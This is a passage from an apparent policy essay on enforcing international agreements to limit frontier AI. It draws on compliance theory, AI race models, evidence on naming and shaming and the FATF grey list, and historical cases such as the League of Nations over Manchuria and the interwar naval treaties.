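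Censure may become less damaging at the same time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute that the parties cannot enforce on each other, and concludes that a state's main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation. A good reputation is valuable mainly to a state that still needs partners. Finke considers it uncertain whether a state with advanced AI would keep gaining from trade with states that lack it.

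Nobody has shown that a decisive lead is possible. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and that lead has not ended the race. But governments act on what they believe about the next systems, so a compact could fail because one party wrongly thought it was about to win.

### Do states need to be punished at all?

Many international lawyers would object that governments do not work out the value of cheating in this way. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their treaties. Officials cannot reconsider every rule each day, so they normally follow the rules. Governments also shape a treaty to suit their interests before they sign, and most of their officials feel bound by it afterwards. Chayes and Chayes think deliberate violation is infrequent, and cite a survey of two centuries of American foreign relations that found only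 forty interesting cases in which there was serious doubt that the country would honour an inconvenient commitment.

On this view, most apparent breaches have more innocent causes. One is ambiguous wording. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 required certain radars to stand "on the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably allowed, and later built another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border, which was not allowed. Another cause is incapacity. To comply with a treaty to cut sulphur dioxide, a government has to change what power stations and drivers do, which requires laws, inspectors and expertise it may lack. Such social and economic changes also take time. The proposed remedies are clearer rules, technical help, better ways to settle disputes, and transparency, rather than punishment,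 which is costly and seldom works.

AI compacts would certainly run into these problems. "Frontier model" is at least as vague as "periphery", and a state without a competent AI regulator might break a testing rule that it intended to keep. But the radar case supports the argument less than it seems to, because Chayes and Chayes themselves report that some observers thought the lack of an American reaction to the earlier radars had encouraged the Soviet Union to build the one at Krasnoyarsk.

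Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary. They compare states to a school orchestra that may make no more mistakes after its rehearsals are cut, but only because it has switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid those that someone would have to enforce. The important measure is therefore how much a treaty demands of them.

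Their model of a tariff treaty shows that deeper agreements need longer punishments. Without a treaty, each side charges a tariff of 100 per cent. The threat to abandon the treaty for two periods after a violation can sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Deeper cuts raise T − R, the reward for cheating, faster than they raise the value of staying in. Even if a violation would end the treaty for ever, and with a discount factor as high as 0.95, the two sides cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

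Arms control provides some support for the theory of Downs and colleagues that deep agreements need enforcement. The second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, SALT II, let the number of land-based missiles with several warheads grow by 40 per cent by 1985, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. It was easy to comply with because it largely matched what both sides already planned. The treaties at the end of the Cold War fit the theory less well. One eliminated a whole class of missiles from Europe and another cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues discount them because the Soviet political system was disappearing. That is reasonable, but if every deep agreement without enforcement has a special explanation, their theory becomes difficult to test. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas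 have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

Both camps cite efforts to control oil pollution from tankers. For more than twenty years, an international body limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged three to thirty times the limit. From 1978 it required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance became almost perfect. Supporters of the management approach credit transparency, since an inspector can see a tank but not a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator around $20,000 a day. The new rule made breaches both easier to detect and more expensive, so this case does not show how much each change contributed to compliance.

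The dispute arises partly because people have different agreements in mind. Reporting incidents or sharing test methods is a small commitment, and states that fail to do it are more likely to need help than punishment. A cap on training would require a government to give up something it badly wants. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure the overall level of compliance, and even their account of the ABM Treaty includes a deterrent. They expected a violation to bring a hostile reaction across the board and endanger cooperation for a long time, which is close to what the formula assumes.

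### A long future delays agreement

A high d means that states care about the future, which makes promises easier to keep. Fearon shows that it can also make it harder for states to agree on terms in the first place. In his model, two states can choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one and holds out in the hope that the other will give way. The longer the deal will last, the more the better terms are worth, and the more reason each state has to hold out.

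In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth a fifth more than the worse one, and both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the model's least efficient outcome, they take a year on average to agree, or two years if they discount the future by 5 per cent. Two years is more than three times the seven-month lead that Finke attributes to the United States, and neither side would have to observe any limit while they negotiated. The result may not carry over to real talks, where negotiators can propose compromises. Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear answer in that case.

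A shorter-term agreement should be quicker to reach, since less depends on its terms. Finke recommends a fixed term for a limit on frontier AI, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely go further. But states have less to lose by cheating on an agreement that will soon expire.

Fearon's model also implies that states have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable. They may instead discuss how to make monitoring feasible, sign something vague for political purposes, or do nothing. The September 2026 call to explore an institution that could enable verification looks like an example of the first, and the G20's principles look like an example of the second. Governments have not yet tried to agree on anything worth cheating on, so the absence of bitter arguments over cheating in AI diplomacy is not a sign of trust.

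### Racing with and without knowledge of rivals

In the repeated game, discovering a breach early is helpful. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a well-known model of an AI race, suggests that other discoveries could be harmful. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works rather than causing a disaster.

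A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The model can be solved under three assumptions: each team knows no team's capability (not even its own), only its own, or every team's. The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

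| µ | Enmity (e) | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A team far ahead can be careful and stay in front, but one that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to keep its lead. A team without this information cannot tell whether cutting precautions would change the result. Full knowledge is not always the most dangerous condition, because in the bottom row, where skill matters less and the teams are less hostile, they are safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own.

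More competitors usually increase the risk. With µ = 2, e = 1 and no knowledge of capability, it rises from zero with two teams to 60 per cent with five. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and suggests that the least cautious of several developers may determine the outcome. Most of these programmes are far from the frontier, so there are far fewer serious competitors.

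The harmful information here is about capability. The teams never learn anything about each other's safety measures beyond what they can work out for themselves. A transparency clause could therefore require states to show that they had tested a model or kept below a compute limit, without making them publish how well the model performed. In practice, evidence of compliance is hard to separate from information about capability, because a record of how much compute a developer used also gives some indication of what it can build. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also get in the way of the trust that states need to reach an agreement. Complete ignorance of rivals' capabilities is no longer possible anyway, since companies release their models and anyone can test them.

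Several of the model's assumptions limit what we can learn from it about compacts. The teams race once and the winner takes everything, so they cannot punish a broken promise or build trust by keeping one. Taking more care always slows a team down, although in practice a developer whose systems fail may lose customers or have to redo work. A disaster is equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes when restating the model. A government would be more careful than the model predicts if it expected the worst damage on its own territory, and less careful if it expected that damage elsewhere. The model also leaves out governments that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

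It also assumes that competitors calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses how 338 people behaved in a race of this general kind. Participants played in pairs and chose in each round between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe moves raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

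The researchers had predicted that people facing a higher maximum risk would play more safely, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, but the other player's last move did. They were more likely to play unsafe after a rival had done so, and also tended to do it when they were behind. The researchers had not planned the analyses that found these patterns, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models. The players were also individuals risking their own setback, whereas governments would be risking a shared disaster.

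Even so, the experiment lets players see a rival's conduct over several rounds, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out. A safe move by one player made the other more likely to switch to safe play. If governments respond the same way, a clause that let each side see the other's precautions could calm a race, but one that also let the weaker side see how far behind it was might intensify it.

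## What public condemnation costs a government

In the last section's formula, the harm from censure, c, was a known quantity. Nobody can measure c for frontier AI yet, because the existing compacts have hardly any procedure for censuring a member. But governments have condemned each other for decades over human rights, climate policy and illicit finance, and researchers have tried to measure the effects.

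### From evidence to cost

A censure harms a government only if several steps succeed. Someone has to gather evidence of a breach, the members of a body have to vote for censure, and the body has to publish a statement. An audience then has to hear of the statement, believe it and do something that the government dislikes. A government that is thinking of cheating will take into account that any of these steps could fail. If it gives the vote only an even chance of passing, deterring it would take a censure twice as harmful as if the vote were certain to pass.

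Critics do not always focus most on the worst offenders. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) compared governments' human rights records in 2000 with the publicity they received from Amnesty International. Eleven countries had the worst possible score for state violence, but only three of them, China, Russia and Sierra Leone, were among the ten countries that Amnesty criticised most. Those ten also included the United Kingdom and the United States. A body that judged AI programmes from public sources might have a similar bias, since it would learn most about the countries whose companies publish most.

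Good evidence may still not lead to a vote to condemn. In August 2022 the UN's human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. Western members of the UN Human Rights Council then proposed a debate on the report, without asking the council to condemn China. They lost by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. In a body that works by consensus, China could have blocked the debate alone.

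Even after a body votes to condemn it, a government can ignore the statement or leave the body, as Japan left the League of Nations in 1933. Its losses depend on who takes notice of the condemnation.

### The government's own public

Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested how voters react when foreign countries criticise their government. They asked American adults to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and had promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent. The treaty has no penalty for missing such a pledge. In the main experiment, each of the 2,884 participants read that the government had done nothing, cut emissions by 5 per cent, or kept the promise in full. Half also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself. The table shows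 how many approved of what the government had done.

| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 per cent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 per cent | 73% | 70% |

Criticism made a large difference only when the government had kept part of its promise. Without criticism, a government that went from partial to full compliance would gain 9 points of approval. It would gain about 30 if other countries criticised partial compliance but not full compliance. This is encouraging for an AI compact because partial compliance is a likely way to cheat. For example, a government might test most new models as promised but exempt the most powerful one.

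In the top row, participants already disapproved of a government that did nothing, and foreign criticism barely increased their disapproval. But they had all read exactly what the government did, so the experiment measures the effect of condemnation separately from the effect of disclosure. Approval was 56 points lower for a government that did nothing than for one that kept its promise. A body that exposed a secret breach might therefore do a government a lot of harm at home, whether or not its members then voted for a censure.

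Governments can also respond to condemnation. In follow-up experiments, the government that had made the 5 per cent cut either apologised and promised to do more, or said that other countries had no right to meddle. The apology reduced the damage from 22 points to 8. Defiance reduced it only to 16 on average; it worked better with Republicans and independents but backfired with Democrats. An apology is easy to make, and Tingley and Tomz leave open how long the public would keep accepting apologies from a government that did not change its policy.

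These results show how voters might react if they heard the criticism, but many would not hear it. They also come from one democracy and one issue. In a similar experiment on a hypothetical treaty to ban explosive weapons, praise from other countries raised public support for joining but shaming did not. Frontier AI may resemble weapons more than climate policy in this respect, because a government accused of building too fast can reply that its rival is doing the same. China's leaders do not face competitive national elections, so a fall in approval would threaten them less directly.

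Foreign criticism can rally people behind their government. In 2014 Ted Cruz, an American senator, proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese dissident. According to Public Seminar, some people in China responded by suggesting "Snowden Street" as the new address of the American embassy in Beijing. *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, a study of such backlash by the political scientist Rochelle Terman, argues that states use shaming most where it is least likely to work, and that it can often make abuses worse, according to the University of Chicago.

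People who take part in climate diplomacy have more faith in public condemnation. UC San Diego describes a survey of more than 800 diplomatic and scientific experts who had registered for the UN climate conferences. Of them, 77 per cent supported using the Paris Agreement's reporting system to name and shame countries, and 57 per cent expected a substantial effect. They know the negotiations well, but they have a professional interest in believing that the agreement works.

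### Friends, rivals and donors

Other governments are the second audience, and they are usually also the critics. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, for example, every UN member submits its human rights record to the others every few years, listens to their recommendations and says publicly which ones it accepts. Terman and Voeten (2017) analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first two rounds in *The relational politics of shame*. States accepted 96 per cent of those that praised them or asked for very little, 84 per cent of those that made a general request, and 56 per cent of those that called for a specific change in behaviour.

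Governments made milder recommendations to states they agreed with more closely in UN votes, and slightly milder ones to military allies. When Tunisia, then a dictatorship, came up for review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke used their time to congratulate it. Japan, which gave it aid, called it a model of democracy.

But criticism from a friend worked better when it did come. Terman and Voeten compared recommendations on the same kind of issue and of similar severity. A state was about 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation if the critic was one standard deviation closer to it in UN voting, and this difference rose to 8 points for the most demanding recommendations. States were also about 5 points more likely to accept recommendations from their arms suppliers. Terman and Voeten argue that a government can dismiss an enemy's complaint as propaganda, but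 a friend who complains is risking something, so the complaint is probably sincere and ignoring it may damage a useful relationship.

States do not always act on the recommendations they accept. An earlier count by UPR Info, which collected the data, found that states had at least partly implemented 48 per cent of the recommendations they accepted and 19 per cent of those they did not accept. Friendly governments may also choose requests they know the other government will find acceptable, and the statistical controls would not fully remove this effect.

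If AI followed the same pattern, the United States would take more notice of criticism from Britain or Japan than from China. But allies like these are also the most likely to keep quiet, so most of the criticism would come from rivals. In Terman's later work on the same UN reviews, adversaries were more likely to shame each other on sensitive issues that undermined the target's legitimacy. A charge of reckless AI development would serve that purpose well, whether or not it was true.

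Other states may respond more strongly to a breach of an AI compact than to human rights abuses. A government that tortures its own citizens does little direct harm to other states, so they have little to gain by making an issue of it. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with disarmament, where every state has an interest in the others' compliance. A secret training run would worry a rival far more than the jailing of a dissident would. The rival might well respond forcefully, but the breach would be its motive, and formal censure would add little.

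*The Cost of Shame* (Lebovic and Voeten, 2009) finds that international institutions, especially the World Bank, lent considerably less to developing countries after the UN Commission on Human Rights, the council's predecessor, condemned them. Total aid from individual governments did not fall. As Terman and Voeten summarise the argument, a condemnation showed lenders that a country had a bad record and too few friends to stop the vote. *UN Human Rights Shaming and Foreign Aid Allocation* (2021) likewise finds that donor governments did not punish leaders by cutting government-to-government aid, but they did send more of their aid through non-governmental organisations.

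Donors give aid for their own reasons, such as military bases or trade, and those reasons remain after a UN vote. An institution with many owners can cut a loan without any one government taking the blame. Either way, the cost falls on countries that need the money. Neither the United States nor China depends on World Bank loans, and both usually have enough support to avoid losing the vote.

### When banks impose the cost

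The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the best case for a body without penalties. The Group of Seven set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also covers terrorist financing. It cannot fine a state. Experts from other countries assess a government's laws and how well they work. If the results are poor and the government does not improve them in time, the FATF puts the country on a public "grey list" and agrees a plan of reforms with it. A second, harsher list includes North Korea and Iran.

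A bank that handles money from a country on one of these lists will usually ask its customers there for more documents, charge them more or close their accounts. Companies in the country then find it harder to borrow and to pay suppliers abroad, and they complain to their government. A country leaves the list once it has carried out its plan and inspectors have visited to confirm this.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that international banks restricted business with listed countries and that these countries responded by passing the laws the FATF wanted. The effect was strongest in countries closely tied to world markets. Thailand, for example, enacted two new laws within about a year of the FATF moving it to a more serious category in February 2012, and it came off the list in June 2013. Kida and Paetzold (2021),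 in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, a far larger cost than any found in research on human rights condemnation.

The FATF has no enforcement powers, but this success depends partly on its influence over how regulators and governments use theirs. National regulators can fine a bank heavily for letting dirty money through, so banks have a selfish reason to avoid customers from listed countries. The FATF also calls on governments to take countermeasures against countries on its harsher list. Most of Morse's evidence concerns the passing of laws, which is easier to achieve than a fall in money laundering.

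The FATF has been much gentler with powerful states. In its 2016 assessment of the United States, it gave the lowest possible rating to the country's rules on identifying who really owns a company, but did not put the country on the list. In 2023 the FATF suspended Russia's membership because of the war in Ukraine, but did not list it, although Ukraine had asked it to.

An AI compact would need outsiders to fill the role that banks play in Morse's argument. That argument suggests that these outsiders must trust the body's assessments and be able to withhold something the assessed country needs. Several kinds of firm might be able to withhold such a thing.

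- Investors provide the money for data centres. They might avoid a developer whose government was in breach, but only if they expected the breach to reduce profits. A breach that put the developer ahead of its competitors could attract them instead.
- Insurers could raise their prices or refuse to cover a developer that skipped agreed tests. A government that wanted the work to continue could offer to cover the losses itself.
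- Business customers abroad could switch to another supplier. They would have a strong reason to do so if their own regulators held them liable for using a system from a country in breach.
- Suppliers of chips and cloud computing could hurt a developer most, but the largest developers are also their best customers.

A bank loses little business by dropping a few clients in a small country, but most of these firms would lose a large share of theirs, so they would probably act only if their governments made them. China poses a greater problem because its state banks and domestic suppliers can replace much of what foreign firms withhold. Such a list would work best on middle-sized countries that host data centres and depend on foreign money and customers. It could help stop developers from moving to a country with lax rules, but it would put little pressure on the two leading powers.

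### Do condemned governments change?

Condemnation might harm a government without changing what it does. Hafner-Burton studied public criticism over human rights in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000, counting criticism in Amnesty International's publications, articles in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. The study then compared this criticism with the following year's levels of political terror, such as killing and torture, on a scale from 0 to 8, and denial of political rights, such as fair elections, on a scale from 0 to 6.

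Hafner-Burton concludes that criticised governments often improved political rights afterwards, but rarely reduced terror and sometimes increased it. The main estimates are weaker than this suggests. For each additional source of criticism, terror was 0.055 points higher and abuses of political rights 0.019 points lower, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Nor are the estimates for UN resolutions alone, the closest of the three sources to censure by an intergovernmental body. The pattern is clearer five years after the criticism, when terror was about 0.2 points higher and abuses of political rights 0.07 points lower, though these are still small changes on such scales.

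Criticism may not have caused the extra terror, since critics tend to speak up when a situation is already getting worse. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this with a second statistical method and got broadly similar results, but warns that the results for terror need particular caution. Two explanations for the pattern would matter for AI. One is that a government can pass an election law more easily than it can control every police officer. The other is that some rulers make a visible concession, such as holding an election, and offset it with abuses elsewhere, such as beating up the opposition. A government criticised for releasing untested models could likewise make testing compulsory for companies while moving its most dangerous work into a classified programme.

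In this study, neither democracies nor states that had ratified the relevant human rights treaties responded better than other states. openDemocracy's *Shaming and blaming* describes more hopeful research on more than 400 human rights organisations. It found that their criticism can change what states do if the organisations have the right partners and conditions. Partners inside the country can keep up the pressure after foreign attention has moved on. Snyder (2019) reviews the field and calls the findings mixed and the support for shaming as a strategy tenuous at best.

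### Disapproval in the laboratory

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to separate the effect of criticism from the effect of the events that provoked it. An experimenter can separate them by adding disapproval to a game and changing nothing else. Experimenters usually choose a public-goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Typically, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, or 1.6 in total. The contributor gets back only 0.4, so a selfish player keeps everything.

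Fehr and Gächter had shown in an earlier experiment that people contribute more if they can pay to reduce the earnings of low contributors. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2002), in *Monetary and non Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, repeated the experiment and added a version in which players could only express disapproval, at no cost to anyone. Disapproval alone raised both contributions and earnings, though by less than monetary punishment did. Players also often paid to punish others even when the threat to do so was not credible, because punishing reduced their own earnings too.

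Disapproval can therefore affect behaviour without a material penalty. But the players were individuals, who may feel embarrassed in a way that a government does not, and they had only small sums to gain by ignoring the group. The gain from breaking a limit on frontier AI could be enormous, and there is no reason to think disapproval would hurt more because the gain was larger.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested a game closer to a compact in *An Experimental Investigation into "Pledge and Review" in Climate Negotiations*. Players chose a group target, pledged individual contributions towards it and then decided how much to contribute. In some groups, members also reviewed one another. The review led people to set higher targets and make bigger pledges, but had little effect on what they contributed. A government's ambitious promises under peer review are thus poor evidence that it will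 keep them, and a review of AI policies would have to examine what governments had done as well as what they planned.

### Treaties with and without enforcement

All this research concerns single issues. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) looked for a general pattern in 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly had no measurable effect, and a few may have done harm.

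For these less successful fields, the researchers compared four features of treaty design: enforcement mechanisms and procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. They conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

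Taken at face value, this result is very bad news for AI compacts, but it should be read with caution. The category of enforcement includes financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty body, and even a compact without enforcement powers can expel a state. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the original plan for the research, also listed naming and shaming as an enforcement mechanism. The result therefore does not show that a body needs the power to fine its members.

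The evidence on security is particularly thin. The synthesis covers only treaties among three or more countries, which excludes the ABM Treaty, SALT II and the other agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union that most resemble a deal between the two leading AI powers. It also relies on quantitative studies, which are hard to do for arms control because there are few treaties and nobody can observe what the parties would have built without them. Finally, it makes a single estimate of the effect of enforcement for security treaties and treaties on the other four subjects combined, so the estimate is little evidence about security in particular.

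The study also has statistical problems. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the researchers converted each one to a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance. It rises with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so a small effect can have a large Z-statistic. Governments also choose which treaties include enforcement, and they may accept it mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case those treaties would have done well without it.

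Another finding is more favourable to weak compacts. Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, reports that treaties had the largest effects when researchers measured from signing, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from entry into force. Hoffman infers that successful treaties work mainly through socialisation, in which officials who negotiate together come to share ideas about proper conduct, and much less through legal obligation. Governments may also sign when they have already decided to change their policies, and the timing alone does not show which explanation is right.

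If socialisation explains it, how governments negotiate may matter as much as the text they agree on. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also tended to have larger effects, perhaps because large groups have to weaken a text until everyone can agree to it. Regular meetings between AI officials from a few governments might then achieve more than a declaration with dozens of signatures, provided the group included the states whose companies build the leading systems.

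## Earlier bodies that faced war and arms races without enforcement

Statistical studies reveal little about security treaties, but individual cases show in more detail how states keep or break their promises. The cases here concern conquest, warships, biological weapons and military coups. Where a body was in charge, it could usually only condemn or exclude the offender.

### The League of Nations and Manchuria

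The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, had more formal authority than any AI compact has today. Its members promised in the Covenant to respect each other's territory and not to go to war over a dispute until three months after the League had reported on it. If a member went to war in breach of this, Article 16 obliged all the others to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. The Council, the League's executive body, could also expel it. But the League relied on its members to cut off trade, and in 1921 its Assembly resolved that each member would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred.

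On the night of 18 September 1931, Japanese officers blew up a stretch of Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, in north-east China, and blamed Chinese soldiers. The Japanese army then occupied the region. In October the Council of the League of Nations voted 13 to 1 for Japan to withdraw its troops, but Japan's vote against blocked the resolution because such decisions required unanimity. In December the Council agreed to send a commission of inquiry under Britain's Lord Lytton. By the time the commission published its report in October 1932, Japan had set up and formally recognised a puppet state, Manchukuo.

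Japan could not veto an Assembly report on the dispute, because the Covenant excluded the votes of the disputing states. On 24 February 1933 the Assembly voted 42 to 1, with Siam abstaining, to adopt a report that drew on Lytton's findings. Time's *The League Crushing Verdict* lists 13 other members that stayed away or did not vote. The report called on Japan to withdraw its troops and on members not to recognise Manchukuo. It was fairly balanced. Time's *The League World v Japan* quotes passages that criticised Chinese propaganda and accepted that Japan had interests in Manchuria. The report also said that Japan had seized the territory "without any declaration of war". But the Assembly did not find that Japan had resorted to war, so Article 16 did not require the other members to impose sanctions.

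The Japanese delegation walked out. Its army was attacking Jehol, a neighbouring Chinese province, while the Assembly voted. Small states such as Sweden, Ireland and Spain had wanted a swift decision against Japan, according to *After the Enquiry the Lytton Report*, but Britain and France, which would have had to do most of the punishing, had tried to persuade Japan to make concessions. When a British delegate raised the question of arms exports, France, Italy and Czechoslovakia called it premature. Britain stopped licensing new arms sales to China and Japan but honoured existing contracts. Chinese diplomats objected that an embargo on both countries would help Japan, which was already much better armed, and Britain soon dropped the measure. The United States, which had never joined the League, endorsed the report's principles in general terms but did not promise to act with the members.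 A resolution of the League of Nations (1933) recorded that members intended to avoid "any isolated action" over Manchuria, which discouraged any of them from punishing Japan alone.

Japan gave notice in March 1933 that it would withdraw from the League of Nations. Two years later, the American dispatch *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State* reported that the withdrawal had taken effect and that the League's lawyers had written a paper on the Pacific islands Japan governed under a League mandate. Japan kept the islands, and in 1937 it began a full-scale war against China.

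This effort failed because no state with the power to hurt Japan was willing to accept the consequences of doing so. The whole world knew about the invasion within days, and the censure was firm, although it took 17 months. The condemnation may even have helped the Japanese government at home, where crowds welcomed its chief delegate back as a hero.

The League did use Article 16 after Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Its sanctions covered loans and some trade but left out oil, iron and coal, according to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*, and Mussolini used them to rally support for the war. The League lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had conquered Ethiopia. Historians disagree about whether tougher sanctions would have worked. Strang (2024), in *Collective failure*, calls an oil embargo potentially the most effective measure, but *1935 sanctions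 against Italy*, which analyses industrial coal consumption records, concludes that Italian industry would have survived a League embargo. Baer (1973) explains in *Sanctions and Security* that members expected limited measures to bring Italy to negotiate eventually, but Ethiopian resistance collapsed first. Slow penalties would have the same weakness against a state that expected to win an AI race within a year.

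The League of Nations expelled only one member, the Soviet Union, for attacking Finland in 1939. The Soviet Union kept fighting until Finland gave up territory three months later.

### Warships that nobody inspected

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restrained the five largest navies for more than a decade without a secretariat, inspectors or penalties. It limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The capital ship limits applied once a country had replaced its older vessels.

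| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The parties scrapped many ships, including some still under construction, and agreed, with a few exceptions, not to start any new capital ships for ten years. They also had to tell each other when they laid down a replacement and how large it would be.

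A government that lied about the number of its ships or the size of their guns would probably have been caught. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes the British Admiralty's view that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for either. Capital ships were enormous, and shipyards usually built them in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could report a breach long before the ship was ready. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of treaties between the world wars, found no sign that the negotiators had considered a control body. Navies apparently relied on their attachés, officers posted to embassies abroad, who seldom complained that they lacked information.

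The signatories of the naval treaties kept to the limits on the number of capital ships, but several cheated on weight. The same study is therefore too generous in concluding that they appear to have honoured the treaties. Italy built cruisers more than 1,000 tons over the limit, and Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, names Japan's Mogami class as probably the worst offender. The Admiralty knew that spies would miss small excesses, but it considered these marginal because spies would notice a large one. Outsiders could detect a ship much more easily than they could tell what it could do. After the treaty lapsed, Japan built the Yamato, the heaviest battleship ever, and American intelligence did not learn the true size of its guns until after the war.

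The treaty barred Japan from adding fortifications to many of its Pacific islands, and American officers, who could not visit them, came to believe that Japan was cheating. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Japanese records do not support this, but the belief helped convince American officials that Japan could not be trusted to honour any treaty.

Competition also moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Washington Naval Treaty*), and the navies were soon building cruisers up to both limits. Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons* (2022) considers this shift to uncontrolled areas typical of arms control. A cap on the compute used to train AI would probably have the same effect, since better data and algorithms would continue to improve AI systems under the cap (Finke).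 In London in 1930, the naval powers responded to the cruiser race, and Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their total cruiser tonnage too. Japan was allowed 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers and 100,450 tons of light ones (EBSCO, *London Naval Treaty*).

All three wanted to save money. Britain had spent heavily on the First World War, Japan could not afford to match the richer powers, and American voters did not want to pay for a race they could have won. The United States did not build all the ships the treaty allowed. This restraint made the treaty easier for Japan to keep, but it also weakened the threat that should have kept Japan in. When Japanese leaders came to want an empire more than savings, and to see the fixed ratio as an insult, the American government could not credibly threaten them with rearmament.

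Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. At talks in London a year later it demanded equality with Britain and the United States, and it walked out when they refused. The treaty ended for all five parties at the end of 1936, and Japan faced no penalty. The two years' notice was still useful, because a battleship took three or four years to build. Finke recommends only four months' notice for an agreement to limit AI, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Rivals would have far less time to respond than they had in 1934.

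### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty did not provide for inspectors or an organisation to oversee it. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members, including Russia and the United States, can veto action there.

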